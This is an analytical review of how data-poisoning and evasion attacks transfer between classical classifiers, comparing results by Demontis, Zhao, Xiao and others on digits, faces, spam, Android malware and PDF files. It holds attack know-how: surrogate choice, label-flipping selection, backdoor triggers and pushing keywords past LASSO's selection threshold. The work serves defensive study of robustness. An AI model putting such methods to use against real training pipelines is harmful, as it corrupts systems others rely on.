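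How well a strongly regularized victim resists poisoning depends heavily on the attacker's surrogate. Poison from the two weakly regularized SVMs leaves all four strongly regularized victims at 7% error or less, but raises the weakly regularized linear SVM's error to 29% or 37%, depending on the surrogate. Strong regularization is therefore an excellent defence against poison from these SVMs, but against poison from strongly regularized logistic regression it works well only if the victim uses an RBF kernel.

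The best surrogate also changes with the amount of poison. Matching the victim's learner and settings works well at 5% poisoning, where a copy of the victim trained on other data does at least as much damage as any other surrogate for seven of the eight victims that can also serve as surrogates (one of the seven is a tie). This holds for five victims at 10%, again with one tie, and for only three at 20%.

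When the victim is a weakly regularized linear SVM, poison from another such SVM raises its error to 30% at 5% poisoning, but four times as many points raise it no further. Poison from strongly regularized logistic regression raises the error to 16%, then 28%, then 40% as the amount of poison increases. The poison digits of a weakly regularized SVM hardly differ from clean digits, so the victim's other training images may outweigh most of the effect of adding more.

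### When transfer beats the white-box attack

At 20% poisoning, the strongly regularized linear SVM has 9% error under the white-box attack, 26% with poison from logistic regression and 23% with poison from ridge. A white-box attacker could have used those same points, since the only limit is on how many points the attacker adds. The 9% figure therefore reflects the attack's failure to find them as much as the SVM's resistance to poisoning.

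The failure probably isn't specific to one training set, because poison from another SVM with the same settings and different images also gives 9%. Demontis and colleagues attribute such cases to a smoother surrogate, but that does not fully explain this one, since the SVM is also strongly regularized and should be smooth. The hinge loss may be responsible, because a clean image beyond the margin has no direct influence on the gradient.

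Another possible reason is that the attacker maximizes the hinge loss on validation images, and a higher loss does not always mean more errors. To find out which explanation is right, one could train the SVM on the logistic poison and compute its validation hinge loss. If the loss is higher than under the white-box attack, the white-box attack stopped at a poor maximum. If it is lower, the white-box attack did maximize the loss more effectively, but the loss was the wrong objective for causing errors. Demontis and colleagues report only errors, not this loss. An easier check would be to start the white-box attack from the logistic poison points and see how much more it can raise the loss.

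The highest error from any of the nine attacks (eight using surrogates and one white-box) better estimates each victim's worst case. Each pair lists the errors in percent, with the weakly regularized victim first and the strongly regularized one second.

| Victim, H / L | Digits, 5% poison | Digits, 20% poison | Faces, 5% poison | Faces, 20% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 30 / 7 | 41 / 26 | 44 / 23 | 47 / 41 |
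| Logistic regression | 25 / 9 | 37 / 28 | 42 / 32 | 45 / 43 |
| Ridge classifier | 16 / 12 | 34 / 32 | 43 / 32 | 47 / 42 |
| RBF SVM | 21 / 5 | 42 / 14 | 35 / 20 | 46 / 39 |

The weakly regularized victim has the higher worst-case error in all sixteen comparisons, but white-box results can misstate the size of the gap. On digits at 20% poisoning, strong regularization lowers the linear SVM's error by 25 points under the white-box attack but by only 15 in the worst case. For logistic regression, the reduction is 3 points under the white-box attack and 9 in the worst case, because the white-box attack on the weakly regularized model was weak.

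These errors are still lower bounds on the error an attacker could cause. A tenth attack could raise any of them, and it might raise the strongly regularized victims' errors most, since gradient ascent seems to have had the most trouble with those models.

### Faces

The face images show more transfer and less benefit from regularization. At 20% poisoning, 75 poison points crafted against strongly regularized logistic regression raise the error of the strongly regularized linear SVM from 17% to 41% and that of the strongly regularized RBF SVM from 14% to 39%. White-box attacks on these victims raise their error to only 30% and 28%. Under the logistic poison, both victims barely beat always guessing the more common class, so an operator could not rely on strong regularization alone.

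The same logistic poison raises the error of all eight SVM, logistic and ridge victims to at least 35%. Against strongly regularized victims, the weakly regularized SVMs are again the least harmful surrogates. Poison from the weakly regularized linear SVM leaves all four of these victims at 17% to 19% error, close to their clean errors, but raises another weakly regularized linear SVM to 47%.

White-box attacks can also be weaker than transferred ones when the victim is weakly regularized. At 5% poisoning, the white-box attack on the weakly regularized linear SVM gives an error of 27%, while poison from the weakly regularized ridge classifier gives 44%. The strongly regularized linear SVM reaches at most 23% under any of the nine attacks. Strong regularization therefore lowers the SVM's error by 8 points under white-box attacks, but by 21 points under the most damaging attack on each victim.

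The results for the strongly regularized RBF SVM also differ between the two datasets. On digits, poison from any linear surrogate leaves it at 5% or less. Even the weakly regularized RBF SVM stays at 4% with poison from strongly regularized logistic regression or ridge, which do the most harm to linear victims. The kernel width may explain this. At $\gamma=0.01$, the setting for digits, two images at a distance of 20 have a similarity of about 0.02, so training on one barely affects the score of the other. The poison digits from strongly regularized linear models end up far from the clean digits, so an RBF victim can assign them the wrong class without much change to its scores for ordinary digits.

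The face experiments used $\gamma=0.001$, which gives a similarity of 0.67 at the same distance. A kernel this wide makes the RBF SVM behave more like a linear model, so poison crafted against a linear model also works on it. Typical distances differ between face images and digits, so this comparison is only suggestive. Training RBF victims on the same poisoned digits with several values of $\gamma$ and a fixed $C$ would test the explanation.

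### Flipped labels instead of new points

Zhao, An and colleagues (2017), in *Efficient Label Contamination Attacks Against Black-Box Learning Models*, studied an attacker who changes the labels of existing training examples without adding new ones, as a dishonest crowdsourcing worker could. Like Muñoz-González's group in the same year, they believed they were the first to study whether poisoning transfers. *Gradient-based Data Subversion Attack Against Binary Classifiers* (2021) credits Zhao and colleagues with extending label attacks from SVMs to other linear classifiers.

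The label-flipping algorithm first trains a linear classifier on data with every label reversed, and takes its weight vector $w^\ast$ as the attacker's ideal. It then searches for a limited number of label changes that turn the surrogate's weight vector $w$ as far as possible towards $w^\ast$, measured by the cosine of the angle between them.

1. Give every training example a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how desirable it is to flip its label.
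2. Flip the labels with the highest numbers, up to the attacker's budget, and retrain the surrogate.
3. Change the numbers in the direction that most increases the cosine, and return to step 2.

Zhao and colleagues kept the best result from 50 random starts. To compute the direction in step 3, they use $w=\sum_i\alpha_i y_i x_i$ and treat the coefficients $\alpha_i$ as fixed when a label changes. Retraining actually changes the coefficients, so this gradient is rougher than the one Demontis's and Biggio's groups use.

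Flipping 30% of the labels can cause far more than 30% errors if the attacker picks the right examples. Suppose ten examples with the label $+1$ have a single feature, equal to 1 for seven of them and 5 for the other three. With a very strong penalty and no offset, the weight has the same sign as the sum of $y_ix_i$, which is 22 here. Flipping three examples at 1 leaves the sum at 16 and changes no decision. Flipping the three examples at 5 makes it $-8$, so the classifier gets all ten original labels wrong. Zhao and colleagues noticed that the points their attack flips are mostly extreme. Every strongly regularized linear learner depends on the same sum, so the same examples are worth flipping against each of them.

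The surrogates were five learners: a linear SVM, logistic regression, a least-squares SVM, and SVMs with a polynomial and an RBF kernel. The least-squares SVM has the loss $(1-yf(x))^2$, which equals $(y-f(x))^2$ when labels are $\pm1$, so it is a ridge classifier with $\alpha=1/(2C)$, except that it also penalizes the offset. The victims were the same five learners plus a decision tree, a nearest-neighbour classifier and naive Bayes.

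The table gives the victims' errors on Spambase, in percent, when the attacker flips 30% of the labels. It omits naive Bayes.

| Surrogate | Linear SVM | Logistic | Least-squares SVM | Polynomial SVM | RBF SVM | Decision tree | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 55 | 53 | 52 | 38 | 45 | 32 | 30 |
| Logistic | 46 | 52 | 52 | 37 | 33 | 31 | 30 |
| Least-squares SVM | 47 | 50 | 50 | 37 | 34 | 32 | 31 |
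| Polynomial SVM | 26 | 27 | 26 | 24 | 26 | 30 | 30 |
| RBF SVM | 17 | 19 | 18 | 16 | 46 | 29 | 29 |

Attacks crafted against the linear learners transfer well to other linear learners and fairly well to the kernel SVMs. Label flips crafted against the RBF surrogate seriously harm only another RBF SVM. On a second dataset, Skin, they raise the RBF SVM's error to 62% but leave the linear SVM with 6%. This agrees with the 2017 finding that poison transfers poorly from the small network to linear models.

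A transferred attack again does more damage than an attack on the victim itself. Label flips chosen on any of the linear models raise the polynomial SVM's error to 37% or 38%, but flips chosen on the polynomial SVM raise it only to 24%. On Skin, flips chosen on the least-squares SVM give the linear SVM an error of 54%, against 44% for flips chosen on the linear SVM. These attacks use a different algorithm from the digit experiments and change labels instead of features, so direct attacks on some learners are weak outside those experiments too.

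Zhao and colleagues conclude that linear models make better surrogates than nonlinear ones, but they did not study how regularization affects transfer. In the digit experiments of Demontis and colleagues, poison from a weakly regularized RBF SVM causes a 37% error rate in a weakly regularized linear SVM, more than poison from another linear SVM with the same settings. Poison from a strongly regularized RBF SVM causes a 15% error rate. How well poison transfers from a nonlinear surrogate to a linear victim can therefore depend on the surrogate's regularization as well as its kernel.

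### Forests and networks as victims

Random forests and neural networks resist transferred poison differently from strongly regularized linear models. Demontis and colleagues tested two versions of the forest and two of the network. The weakly constrained forest (H) let its 100 decision trees grow without limit, and the other (L) stopped them at a depth of 6. The two networks differed only in weight decay. The victims also included a convolutional network. The table gives the lowest and highest errors, in percent, that the eight surrogates cause at 20% poisoning.

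| Victim | Digits, no poison | Digits, 20% poison | Faces, no poison | Faces, 20% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, H | 5 | 5 | 21 | 24–30 |
| Random forest, L | 5 | 5–6 | 22 | 24–31 |
| Network, H | 4 | 5–12 | 16 | 24–33 |
| Network, L | 4 | 4–11 | 17 | 23–34 |
| Convolutional network | 4 | 3–11 | 26 | 33–37 |

On digits, no surrogate damages the forests noticeably, and the networks stay at 12% or below. A forest of unlimited depth can fit almost any training set, so it should be among the most damaged models if high capacity made a model vulnerable. These results don't contradict the rule that more complex models take more damage, because that rule applies only within one learning algorithm, but they do show that it can't rank the vulnerability of different kinds of models.

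Within each kind of victim, the regularization setting that should control complexity makes hardly any difference to the effect of transferred poisoning, at least over the range that the experiments covered. On both digits and faces, the networks with and without weight decay differ in error by at most 2 points, whichever surrogate supplies the poison, and the two forests never differ by more than a point.

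Demontis and colleagues suggest that high-capacity models can fit outlying training examples, such as strongly altered digits with false labels, without changing how they classify other examples. A linear model has a single weight vector, so to fit a distant poison point it must turn the boundary it uses for every other example. Demontis and colleagues did not test this possible explanation.

Their own measurements partly support this explanation. If it is right, poison that lies among the clean examples should hurt a network more than poison far from them, because the network can't isolate it as easily. On digits, the network without weight decay has a 12% error rate with the barely altered poison from the weakly regularized linear SVM, and 5% with the visibly altered poison from strongly regularized logistic regression. On faces the order reverses, with 24% for the SVM's poison and 33%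 for the logistic model's.

The shallow forest also fits the explanation poorly. A tree of depth 6 has at most 64 leaves for 625 training examples, so it can't give every poison point its own leaf. Yet the shallow forest resists poisoning as well as the unlimited one. Perhaps 64 leaves are enough, since many of the poison digits look alike. Or forests may resist because they average many trees, each usually trained on a random sample of the data. That would limit the influence of any single poison point, whatever the capacity of the trees.

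Three experiments could separate these explanations.

- Measure how often the poisoned forest or network predicts the false labels of the poison points. If it fits them and still classifies clean test images correctly, the explanation holds. A model that ignores the poison altogether is resistant for some other reason.
- Train a single unlimited tree on the poisoned digits and compare it with the forest. Similar resistance would point to capacity, and a much larger error would point to averaging.
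- Give the network fewer and fewer hidden units, with the same poison each time. The error should rise as capacity falls.

Low transfer errors also don't show that these models are safe, because none of the poison was made for them. Demontis and colleagues knew of no poisoning attack on random forests. Networks can be attacked directly with the back-gradient attack, which raised the 10-unit network's error on Spambase to 25% when the poison was computed on that network. High capacity didn't protect the network, which had more than 550 weights and only 100 clean examples to fit.

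In the label-flipping results on Spambase, the decision tree's error stays between 29% and 32% for every surrogate, and the nearest-neighbour classifier's between 29% and 31%. These narrow ranges may not support the capacity explanation, because the errors appear to be measured on the training examples, as accuracy was when Zhao and colleagues compared attack budgets. A nearest-neighbour classifier that consults one neighbour returns each training example's own label, so if 30% of those labels are false, it disagrees with exactly 30% of the original labels, whichever ones the attacker chose. Its error on those examples reflects memorization of the training set and doesn't measure how many errors it would make on new e-mails.

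A more recent experiment does measure errors on separate test images. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (Khan and Abusaqer, 2026) compares logistic regression, a linear SVM and a random forest of 100 trees on handwritten digits and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. The models were trained on 8,000 images from all ten classes and tested on 2,000, with the labels of 5%, 10% or 20% of the training images replaced by random wrong ones. The table gives the accuracy in percent.

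| Dataset and model | Clean | 5% flipped | 10% flipped | 20% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, logistic regression | 90.1 | 87.7 | 85.9 | 83.0 |
| Digits, linear SVM | 84.0 | 81.3 | 80.5 | 79.1 |
| Digits, random forest | 94.8 | 94.2 | 94.4 | 94.0 |
| Clothing, logistic regression | 83.0 | 81.1 | 79.8 | 78.0 |
| Clothing, linear SVM | 76.7 | 71.5 | 70.1 | 70.7 |
| Clothing, random forest | 84.6 | 83.9 | 84.0 | 84.4 |

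The random forest loses less than one percentage point in every case, while the linear models lose up to 7 points. Khan and Abusaqer used a single random seed, so small differences mean little, as the linear SVM's slight recovery between 10% and 20% on clothing shows, but the gap between the forest and the linear models is large enough to trust.

The experiment doesn't test transfer, though, because random flips require no surrogate and the same kind of corruption reaches every model. It doesn't test regularization either, since Khan and Abusaqer neither varied nor reported it. The linear SVM's accuracy on clean digits is 6 points below logistic regression's. A better choice of penalty might have narrowed that gap and changed how much accuracy the SVM lost under poisoning.

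Their second attack tests the capacity explanation more directly. They added a white 3×3 square to the corner of some training images and relabelled these images as class 0. At all three poisoning rates, the random forest learned to assign class 0 to every digit with the square, and its accuracy on unmarked digits fell by half a point at most. So a forest can fit unusual examples with false labels while its other predictions stay nearly unchanged, as Demontis and colleagues suppose. But the two linear models did nearly the same. At 5% poisoning on digits, they assigned class 0 to more than 98% of the marked images and lost less than a point of accuracy on the unmarked ones. The corner pixels are almost always black in ordinary digits, so a linear model can put large weights on them with little effect on its other predictions. The poison digits from strongly regularized surrogates change pixels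 that ordinary digits also use, and no linear model can fit those poison digits separately.

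## Evasion and poisoning transfer measured in one framework

Demontis and colleagues ran evasion attacks as well as poisoning attacks, with the same algorithm and the same kinds of learner, so the two can be compared directly. The poisoning results alone can't distinguish the effects of regularization that are specific to poisoning from those common to transfer attacks in general.

### What the experiments shared and what differed

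Both attacks use the gradient ascent described earlier. The definitions of $S$, $R$ and $V$ also stay the same, except that poisoning uses the validation loss in place of the evasion loss $-y f(x)$. For each attack, the researchers record the error that the points computed on each surrogate cause in each victim.

Demontis and colleagues let the evasion attacker use the whole permitted change to make the surrogate as confident as possible in the wrong class, because such inputs transfer better than inputs altered only until the surrogate misclassifies them. Against nonlinear surrogates, they also run the gradient ascent a second time, starting near an example of the opposite class, to avoid poor local maxima. They describe this second start only for evasion.

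The experiments differed in several other ways:

| | Evasion, digits | Evasion, Android apps | Poisoning, digits | Poisoning, faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 5,900 | 30,000 | 500 | 300 |
| Largest attack | distance of 5 per image | 30 added features per app | 125 added images | 75 added images |
| Surrogates | 10 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Victims | 12 | 12 | 13 | 13 |
| Logistic regression, $C$ (H / L) | 10 / 1 | 10 / 1 | 10 / 0.01 | 10 / 0.1 |
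| Ridge classifier, $\alpha$ (H / L) | 1 / 10 | 1 / 10 | 10 / 100 | 1 / 100 |

The two additional surrogates in the evasion experiments are neural networks. An attacker can compute an evasion gradient without differentiating through training, so the computation is as easy on a network as on a linear model.

The labels H and L (high and low complexity) correspond to different amounts of regularization in the evasion and poisoning experiments. For logistic regression, the penalty's weight relative to the average loss is $1/(Cn)$. This is 1/5,900 for the strongly regularized (L) model in the digit evasion experiment and 1/5,000 for the weakly regularized (H) model in the digit poisoning experiment, so the two are regularized about equally. For ridge, the weakly regularized poisoning victim has a penalty about 12 times as heavy as the strongly regularized evasion victim's.

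### Victims of evasion

The Android data come from Drebin, a collection of about 120,000 legitimate and 5,000 malicious apps. Each app is represented by yes-or-no features, such as whether it requests a certain permission or has a certain suspicious web address in its code. Demontis and colleagues kept the 5,000 most informative features. The attacker could only add features to a malicious app, since removing some might break it. For apps, the error is the share of malware the classifier accepts when its threshold is set to flag 0.5% of legitimate apps.

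The table gives the white-box error in percent, with the weakly regularized victim first. $\varepsilon$ is the largest permitted change, measured as a distance for digits and as the number of added features for apps.

| Victim, H / L | Digits, $\varepsilon=1$ | Digits, $\varepsilon=2$ | Apps, $\varepsilon=5$ | Apps, $\varepsilon=30$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 96 / 19 | 100 / 79 | 98 / 27 | 100 / 95 |
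| Logistic regression | 89 / 60 | 100 / 98 | 84 / 57 | 100 / 100 |
| Ridge classifier | 100 / 83 | 100 / 100 | 99 / 34 | 100 / 100 |
| RBF SVM | 17 / 10 | 81 / 66 | 49 / 17 | 91 / 75 |
| Neural network | 31 / 21 | 90 / 73 | 57 / 35 | 100 / 97 |

Strong regularization helps every learner resist evasion when the permitted change is small. The differences between strongly and weakly regularized learners are significant for all five at $\varepsilon=1$ on digits and $\varepsilon=5$ on apps (p < 0.01). At $\varepsilon=5$ on digits, every victim misclassifies every image, so regularization no longer protects them. Larger poisoning budgets caused a similar loss of protection, but only for some learners.

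If we ignore the limits on pixel values, an attacker succeeds against a linear victim exactly when the test image's distance from the boundary, $|f(x)|/\|w\|$, is less than $\varepsilon$. Gradient size alone does not determine the error, because halving every weight and the offset halves $S$ without changing any decision.

A constructed example shows how the penalty changes this distance. The data has ten examples at $(3,\,0.2)$ and one at $(-0.5,\,0.2)$, all labelled $+1$, and eleven mirror images with opposite signs and the label $-1$. Only the second feature separates the classes perfectly. An SVM at $C=100$ learns the weights $(0,\,5)$, which classify everything correctly but put every example only 0.2 from the boundary. At $C=0.01$ it learns about $(0.33,\,0.03)$, which misclassifies the example at $(-0.5,\,0.2)$ and its mirror image but puts the other twenty 3.0 from the boundary. With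 $\varepsilon=1$, the attacker can make the first SVM misclassify all 22 examples but can't add to the second SVM's 2 errors. Lowering $C$ from 100 to 0.01 reduces the norm of the weights 15-fold and increases the typical distance 15-fold.

In this example $S$ gives the right ranking because the SVM's objective fixes the scale of the scores, with the margin at a score of 1. Gradient size also gives the right ranking for the RBF SVMs on digits. In their conference talk, Demontis and colleagues give an average gradient size of 0.16 for the weakly regularized SVM and 0.08 for the strongly regularized one, while the errors at $\varepsilon=1$ are 17% and 10%, respectively.

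For apps, the attacker can change only a limited number of features, so $S$ is the largest entry of the gradient instead of its length. A penalty on squared weights favours spreading a score over many features, because ten weights of 0.1 add up to as much as one weight of 1 but incur a tenth of the penalty. A malware author who can add only five features therefore achieves less against a strongly regularized linear model.

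Random forests resisted all transferred poison on digits, but they were the victims most vulnerable to transferred evasion, which raised their error from 2% to between 43% and 54% at $\varepsilon=1$. Demontis and colleagues found a tree that tested whether a pixel exceeded 0.002. The attack changed that pixel from 0 to 0.028, which no human would notice, and the tree's prediction switched from 9 to 8. A digit attack alters nearly every pixel slightly, so it probably crosses some threshold on every path. The attack on apps alters only a few features, and the forests' error stayed at 15% or less even with 30 added features.

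### Surrogates for evasion

Transferred attacks are far weaker than white-box attacks when $\varepsilon$ is small. At $\varepsilon=1$, the weakly regularized linear SVM has a 96% error under the white-box attack but at most 28% under attacks from surrogates trained on as much data as the target. The strongly regularized SVM has a 19% error under the white-box attack and at most 14% under the transferred ones. Stronger regularization therefore lowers the white-box error by 77 points but the worst transferred error by only 14.

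No surrogate beat the white-box attack in any evasion experiment, although several did in poisoning. For linear victims, this is because the loss $-y f(x)$ is linear in the altered input, so gradient ascent can't get stuck at a poor local maximum. It finds the permitted input that maximizes the loss, and if that input doesn't fool the victim, no other permitted input can. These guarantees don't hold for poisoning attacks.

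The next table gives each surrogate's transfer rate in percent, averaged over twelve victims, again with H first. The attacker trained the surrogate either on a set as large as the victim's or on a fifth of that set.

| Surrogate, H / L | Digits, $\varepsilon=2$, all data | Digits, $\varepsilon=2$, a fifth | Apps, $\varepsilon=30$, all data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 22 / 69 | 41 / 64 | 43 / 62 |
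| Logistic regression | 31 / 51 | 51 / 57 | 53 / 64 |
| Ridge classifier | 21 / 43 | 18 / 39 | 25 / 44 |
| RBF SVM | 57 / 68 | 57 / 64 | 51 / 62 |
| Neural network | 56 / 66 | 55 / 58 | 58 / 62 |

The strongly regularized version is the better surrogate in all fifteen comparisons. Demontis and colleagues attribute this to its lower loss variance $V$. They note that strongly regularized surrogates work nearly as well with a fifth of the data.

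The weakly regularized linear SVM's transfer rate, by contrast, falls from 41% to 22% with five times as much training data. Instability from sampling should shrink as the training set grows, so it can't easily explain the fall. A more likely cause is that a larger set contains more awkward digits, and an SVM at $C=100$ adjusts its boundary to fit each of them. As noted earlier, the same $C$ also regularizes less when there are more examples. But the same scaling applies to ridge, which hardly changes, so this effect is at most part of the explanation.

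The gradient alignments suggest a simple account of why strongly regularized models make better evasion surrogates. For linear models, $R$ is the cosine between the two weight vectors. Suppose every weight vector is the sum of a component along a direction shared by all the learners and a component that depends on the training sample and is unrelated between samples. Let $q$ be the cosine between a model's weights and the shared direction.

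1. Two models trained on different samples then have an alignment of $q_1q_2$.
2. Two copies of the same model have $q^2$, so $q$ is the square root of the measured alignment between copies. On digits, the copies align at 0.14 for the weakly regularized linear SVM and at 0.88 for the strongly regularized one. This gives $q=0.37$ and $q=0.94$.
3. The predicted alignment between the two versions is $0.37\times0.94\approx0.35$. The measured values are 0.32 and 0.35, depending on which model is the surrogate.

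The weakly regularized SVM is therefore closer to a strongly regularized surrogate than to another copy of itself, and an attacker gains nothing by imitating its weak penalty. At $\varepsilon=1$, attacks crafted on a copy cause 9% error in this victim, while attacks crafted on the strongly regularized SVM cause 28%. Of the ten victims that can also serve as surrogates, only the strongly regularized linear and RBF SVMs are most vulnerable to attacks crafted on a copy of themselves.

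The account also works for logistic regression. It predicts an alignment of 0.67 between the strongly regularized logistic model and SVM, and the measured values are 0.63 and 0.64. It fits ridge less well, predicting 0.64 for the strongly regularized version against a measured value of about 0.50. On the Android data, ridge aligns even less with the other learners. The weakly regularized ridge classifier and linear SVM align at only 0.03 to 0.04, though two copies of that ridge classifier align at 0.53. The attacker does need the right learner here, since with five added features the best surrogate for each ridge victim is a copy of itself.

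On the Android data, $R$ correlates at .91 with the similarity of the two perturbations and at .69 with the ratio of transferred to white-box error, over 100 pairs of evasion surrogates and victims. On digits the correlations are .99 and .91. The error-ratio correlation may be lower on Android partly because the attacks there are constrained differently, while the cosine formula for $R$ applies to attacks limited by Euclidean distance.

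### Why poisoning might need a matching surrogate

The advice to match the surrogate's regularization to the victim's in poisoning attacks is based on the claim that the poisoning objective varies little between training samples, so the surrogate's alignment with the victim determines how well the attack transfers.

This is partly correct. $V$ stays small in the poisoning experiments, even though they use only 500 training images, which should increase it. But on digits, $V$ is roughly $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-3}$ in evasion, which overlaps with its range in poisoning. The two losses also have different scales, so their values of $V$ are not strictly comparable.

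More importantly, $V$ measures how much the height of the loss changes, whereas the attacker cares about whether its maximum moves. The similarity between attacks computed on two copies of a learner, trained on different images, measures that more directly. These are the correlations on digits, at $\varepsilon=5$ for evasion and 20% for poisoning:

| Learner | Evasion, H / L | Poisoning, H / L |
|---|---|---|
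| Linear SVM | .31 / .89 | .36 / .50 |
| Logistic regression | .38 / .58 | .48 / .92 |
| Ridge classifier | .35 / .55 | .87 / .93 |
| RBF SVM | .74 / .90 | .49 / .41 |

If the poisoning objective were more stable, the poisoning column should have higher values than the evasion column. It does for ridge and logistic regression, though their heavier penalties in the poisoning experiment probably account for some of the increase. For the strongly regularized SVMs, the attacks are much less reproducible in poisoning than in evasion, even though $C$ is the same. The stability explanation therefore fits two of the four learners.

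Alignment predicts poisoning transfer much less well than it predicts evasion transfer. For poisoning, its correlation with the error ratio is .31. Their reason also implies that alignment should predict poisoning transfer at least as well as evasion transfer.

The shared-direction account suggests another reason when it is applied to the correlations between perturbations as well as to the alignments. For the strongly regularized linear SVM and logistic regression, it predicts a correlation of .72 in evasion, where the measured values are .67 and .68. In poisoning it predicts .68 for the same pair, but both measured values are .30. Two learners can thus be evaded by similar changes to a digit but harmed most by different training images, and the difference is larger than sampling noise can produce. An evasion gradient reflects only the final decision rule, which is largely the same across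 competent classifiers. A poisoning gradient also depends on how the learner responds to a new example, and the hinge loss differs from the logistic and squared losses in that response.

This reason supports matching the learner more than matching the strength of its penalty. The poisoning correlations between the two versions of the linear SVM, and between the two versions of ridge, are about what sampling noise alone would give. Only logistic regression shows a clear extra difference, with a measured correlation of .46 compared with the .66 predicted from sampling noise alone.

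The contrast between the two attacks also depends on how surrogates are compared. For evasion, Demontis and colleagues look for the surrogate that does best on average over all victims, while the advice on poisoning concerns the best surrogate for a particular victim. If we average over victims for poisoning too, a strongly regularized logistic or ridge surrogate has the highest transfer rate, sometimes tied, at every poisoning fraction on both digits and faces. An attacker who knows nothing about the victim would therefore choose a strongly regularized surrogate for either attack. They would choose a linear SVM only for evasion, where it is among the best surrogates on digits, because it is the worst surrogate for poisoning.

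In their talk, Demontis and colleagues state the matching rule for poisoning without the paper's exception for strongly regularized logistic regression and ridge.

### Nearly unchanged and visibly altered images

Evasion images follow the same pattern as the poison digits, with visible changes only when the attacker crafts them against strongly regularized models. For two sample digits, Demontis and colleagues list the smallest change that makes each SVM err:

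| Victim | One digit | Another digit |
|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM, H | 0.45 | 0.95 |
| Linear SVM, L | 1.7 | 2.35 |
| RBF SVM, H | 0.85 | 2.65 |
| RBF SVM, L | 1.1 | 2.9 |

A distance of 0.45 spread evenly over 784 pixels changes each pixel by about 4 of the 255 grey levels, which is hard to see. A distance of 1.7 changes each pixel by about 15 levels.

Demontis and colleagues give two reasons for the difference. A tiny change is enough to fool a model with large input gradients, and the irregular loss of a complex model has local maxima closer to the starting point. The second reason can't apply to evading a linear SVM, whose loss has local maxima only at the edge of the permitted region, so the whole difference there comes from the distance between the image and the decision boundary. If the attacker uses the full allowance, as in the transfer experiments, the altered images for H and L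 models have moved about equally far. They differ visibly only when the attacker stops at the first error.

Poisoning has no such distance limit, so the poison point moves until the gradient ascent stops, which happens farther away when the penalty is strong. In the limit of very strong regularization, the poisoning gradient derived earlier depends on the validation data and the false label but not on the position of the poison point. The loss then rises at a constant rate in one direction, and the ascent continues until the pixels reach 0 or 1. In an SVM, the penalty also caps the poison point's coefficient at $C$. Once the coefficient reaches this cap, the attacker can increase the point's effect on the weights only by changing its features.

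At $C=100$ a mislabelled digit's coefficient can be large from the start, so the digit does considerable harm before it moves. As it moves, the other training points' coefficients keep changing, which puts kinks in the validation loss and probably creates nearby maxima where the ascent stops. This makes the paper's second reason plausible here. In evasion, small visible changes indicate an easily fooled victim, but in poisoning they may also mean that the attack stopped too early.

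### From the preprint to the conference paper

The study changed considerably between the preprint, which first appeared in September 2018, and the conference paper of August 2019. A preprint text by Demontis and colleagues describes transfer as a connection between regularization and the size of input gradients. It defines and plots $V$, but has no significance tests and no correlations between the three quantities and the measured transfer. The conference paper replaces regularization with model complexity, which it defines and warns against comparing across learning algorithms.

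The conference paper's experiments are larger and better matched than the preprint's. For evasion on digits, the preprint trains victims on 3,000 images and surrogates on 1,000, with five repetitions, while the conference paper trains each on 5,900, with ten repetitions. The extra repetitions were necessary for the two-sided binomial test, because even a unanimous result over five repetitions gives a p-value of 0.06, which is above the usual significance threshold.

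The pairs of neural networks also changed. In the preprint, the networks on digits differ in size, with 200 or 50 hidden units. In the conference paper, they have the same number of units and differ in regularization, through weight decay, so the two sets of network results don't replicate each other.

In the preprint, Demontis and colleagues call gradient alignment a reliable way to identify good surrogates for both evasion and poisoning. The correlations in their conference paper support this for evasion but much less for poisoning, yet the paper's advice on poisoning is almost the same as the preprint's. They released their code in SecML, a Python library, so others can rerun the comparison with equal penalties in the two attacks.

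## Regularization chosen by a victim whose data are already poisoned

Demontis and colleagues chose each victim's penalty before the attack and kept it fixed while they added poison. Operators who retrain a model on new data often retune its penalty too, so poison can change both the penalty and the weights. A label such as SVM-L describes the victim before the attack and may no longer fit afterwards. The theoretical limit on how far poison can move the weights also assumes a fixed penalty.

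Whether regularization protects a victim depends on the data the operator uses to tune it. Some operators tune once, on data collected before any attack. Others retune on all the data they have received, including the poison, and a few can retune on a small set of examples from sources they trust. Papers disagree about this protection mostly because they assume operators who tune on different data.

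### Poisoning LASSO, ridge and the elastic net

Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2015), in *Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?*, attacked three linear learners that share the squared loss but differ in their penalty. Ridge regression penalizes the sum of squared weights (L2). LASSO penalizes the sum of their absolute values (L1), which sets many weights to exactly zero and so selects features. The elastic net combines the two penalties, here with equal weight. Each learner classified PDF files as malicious or harmless from counts of 114 keywords. Each trained on 300 files, and the results are averages over five random draws.

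Adding 75 poison files (a poisoning fraction of 20%) raised LASSO's error from 2% to 20% and raised the error of the other two slightly less. Randomly copying files and flipping their labels did far less damage. Poison that the attacker computed on a separate set of 300 files worked about as well as poison computed on the victim's own data. The attacker knew the learning algorithm in both cases, so these results show transfer between datasets but don't test transfer between learners.

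Feature selection deteriorated much earlier than accuracy. Xiao and colleagues compared the 30 keywords with the largest weights before and after the attack, using an index that is 1 for identical sets and 0 for the overlap expected by chance (about 8 shared keywords out of 30). With fewer than 16 poison files, LASSO's index was already close to zero. Ridge was more robust, which they attribute to it spreading weight more evenly over the features.

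The formula for their poisoning gradient suggests another reason. Ridge adds $\lambda$ to the objective's curvature in every direction, which dampens the weights' response when a poison point moves, and this elastic net adds $\lambda/2$. LASSO adds no curvature because an absolute value has none away from zero, so its penalty selects features but does not dampen the response of their weights.

LASSO is also vulnerable at the threshold where features enter the model. A feature gets a nonzero weight only if the absolute value of its average product with the model's residuals exceeds $\lambda$. Suppose $\lambda=0.05$, the model has no offset, and an unselected keyword has an average of 0.04 over 300 clean files. Adding four poison files that contain only this keyword, each with a feature value of 1 and a residual of 1, raises the average to 0.053, so the keyword enters the model. An attacker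 who can see the training set can search for such a keyword. An attacker who has only similar data may pick the wrong one, because sampling noise partly determines which keywords lie near the threshold.

*A Separation Result Between Data-oblivious and Data-aware Poisoning Attacks* (2020) constructs a LASSO feature-selection problem and proves that, with high probability, it withstands any attacker who cannot see the data, although an attacker who can see them needs only a few poisoned points. The empirical success of surrogate data against the PDF classifiers therefore need not hold for LASSO in general.

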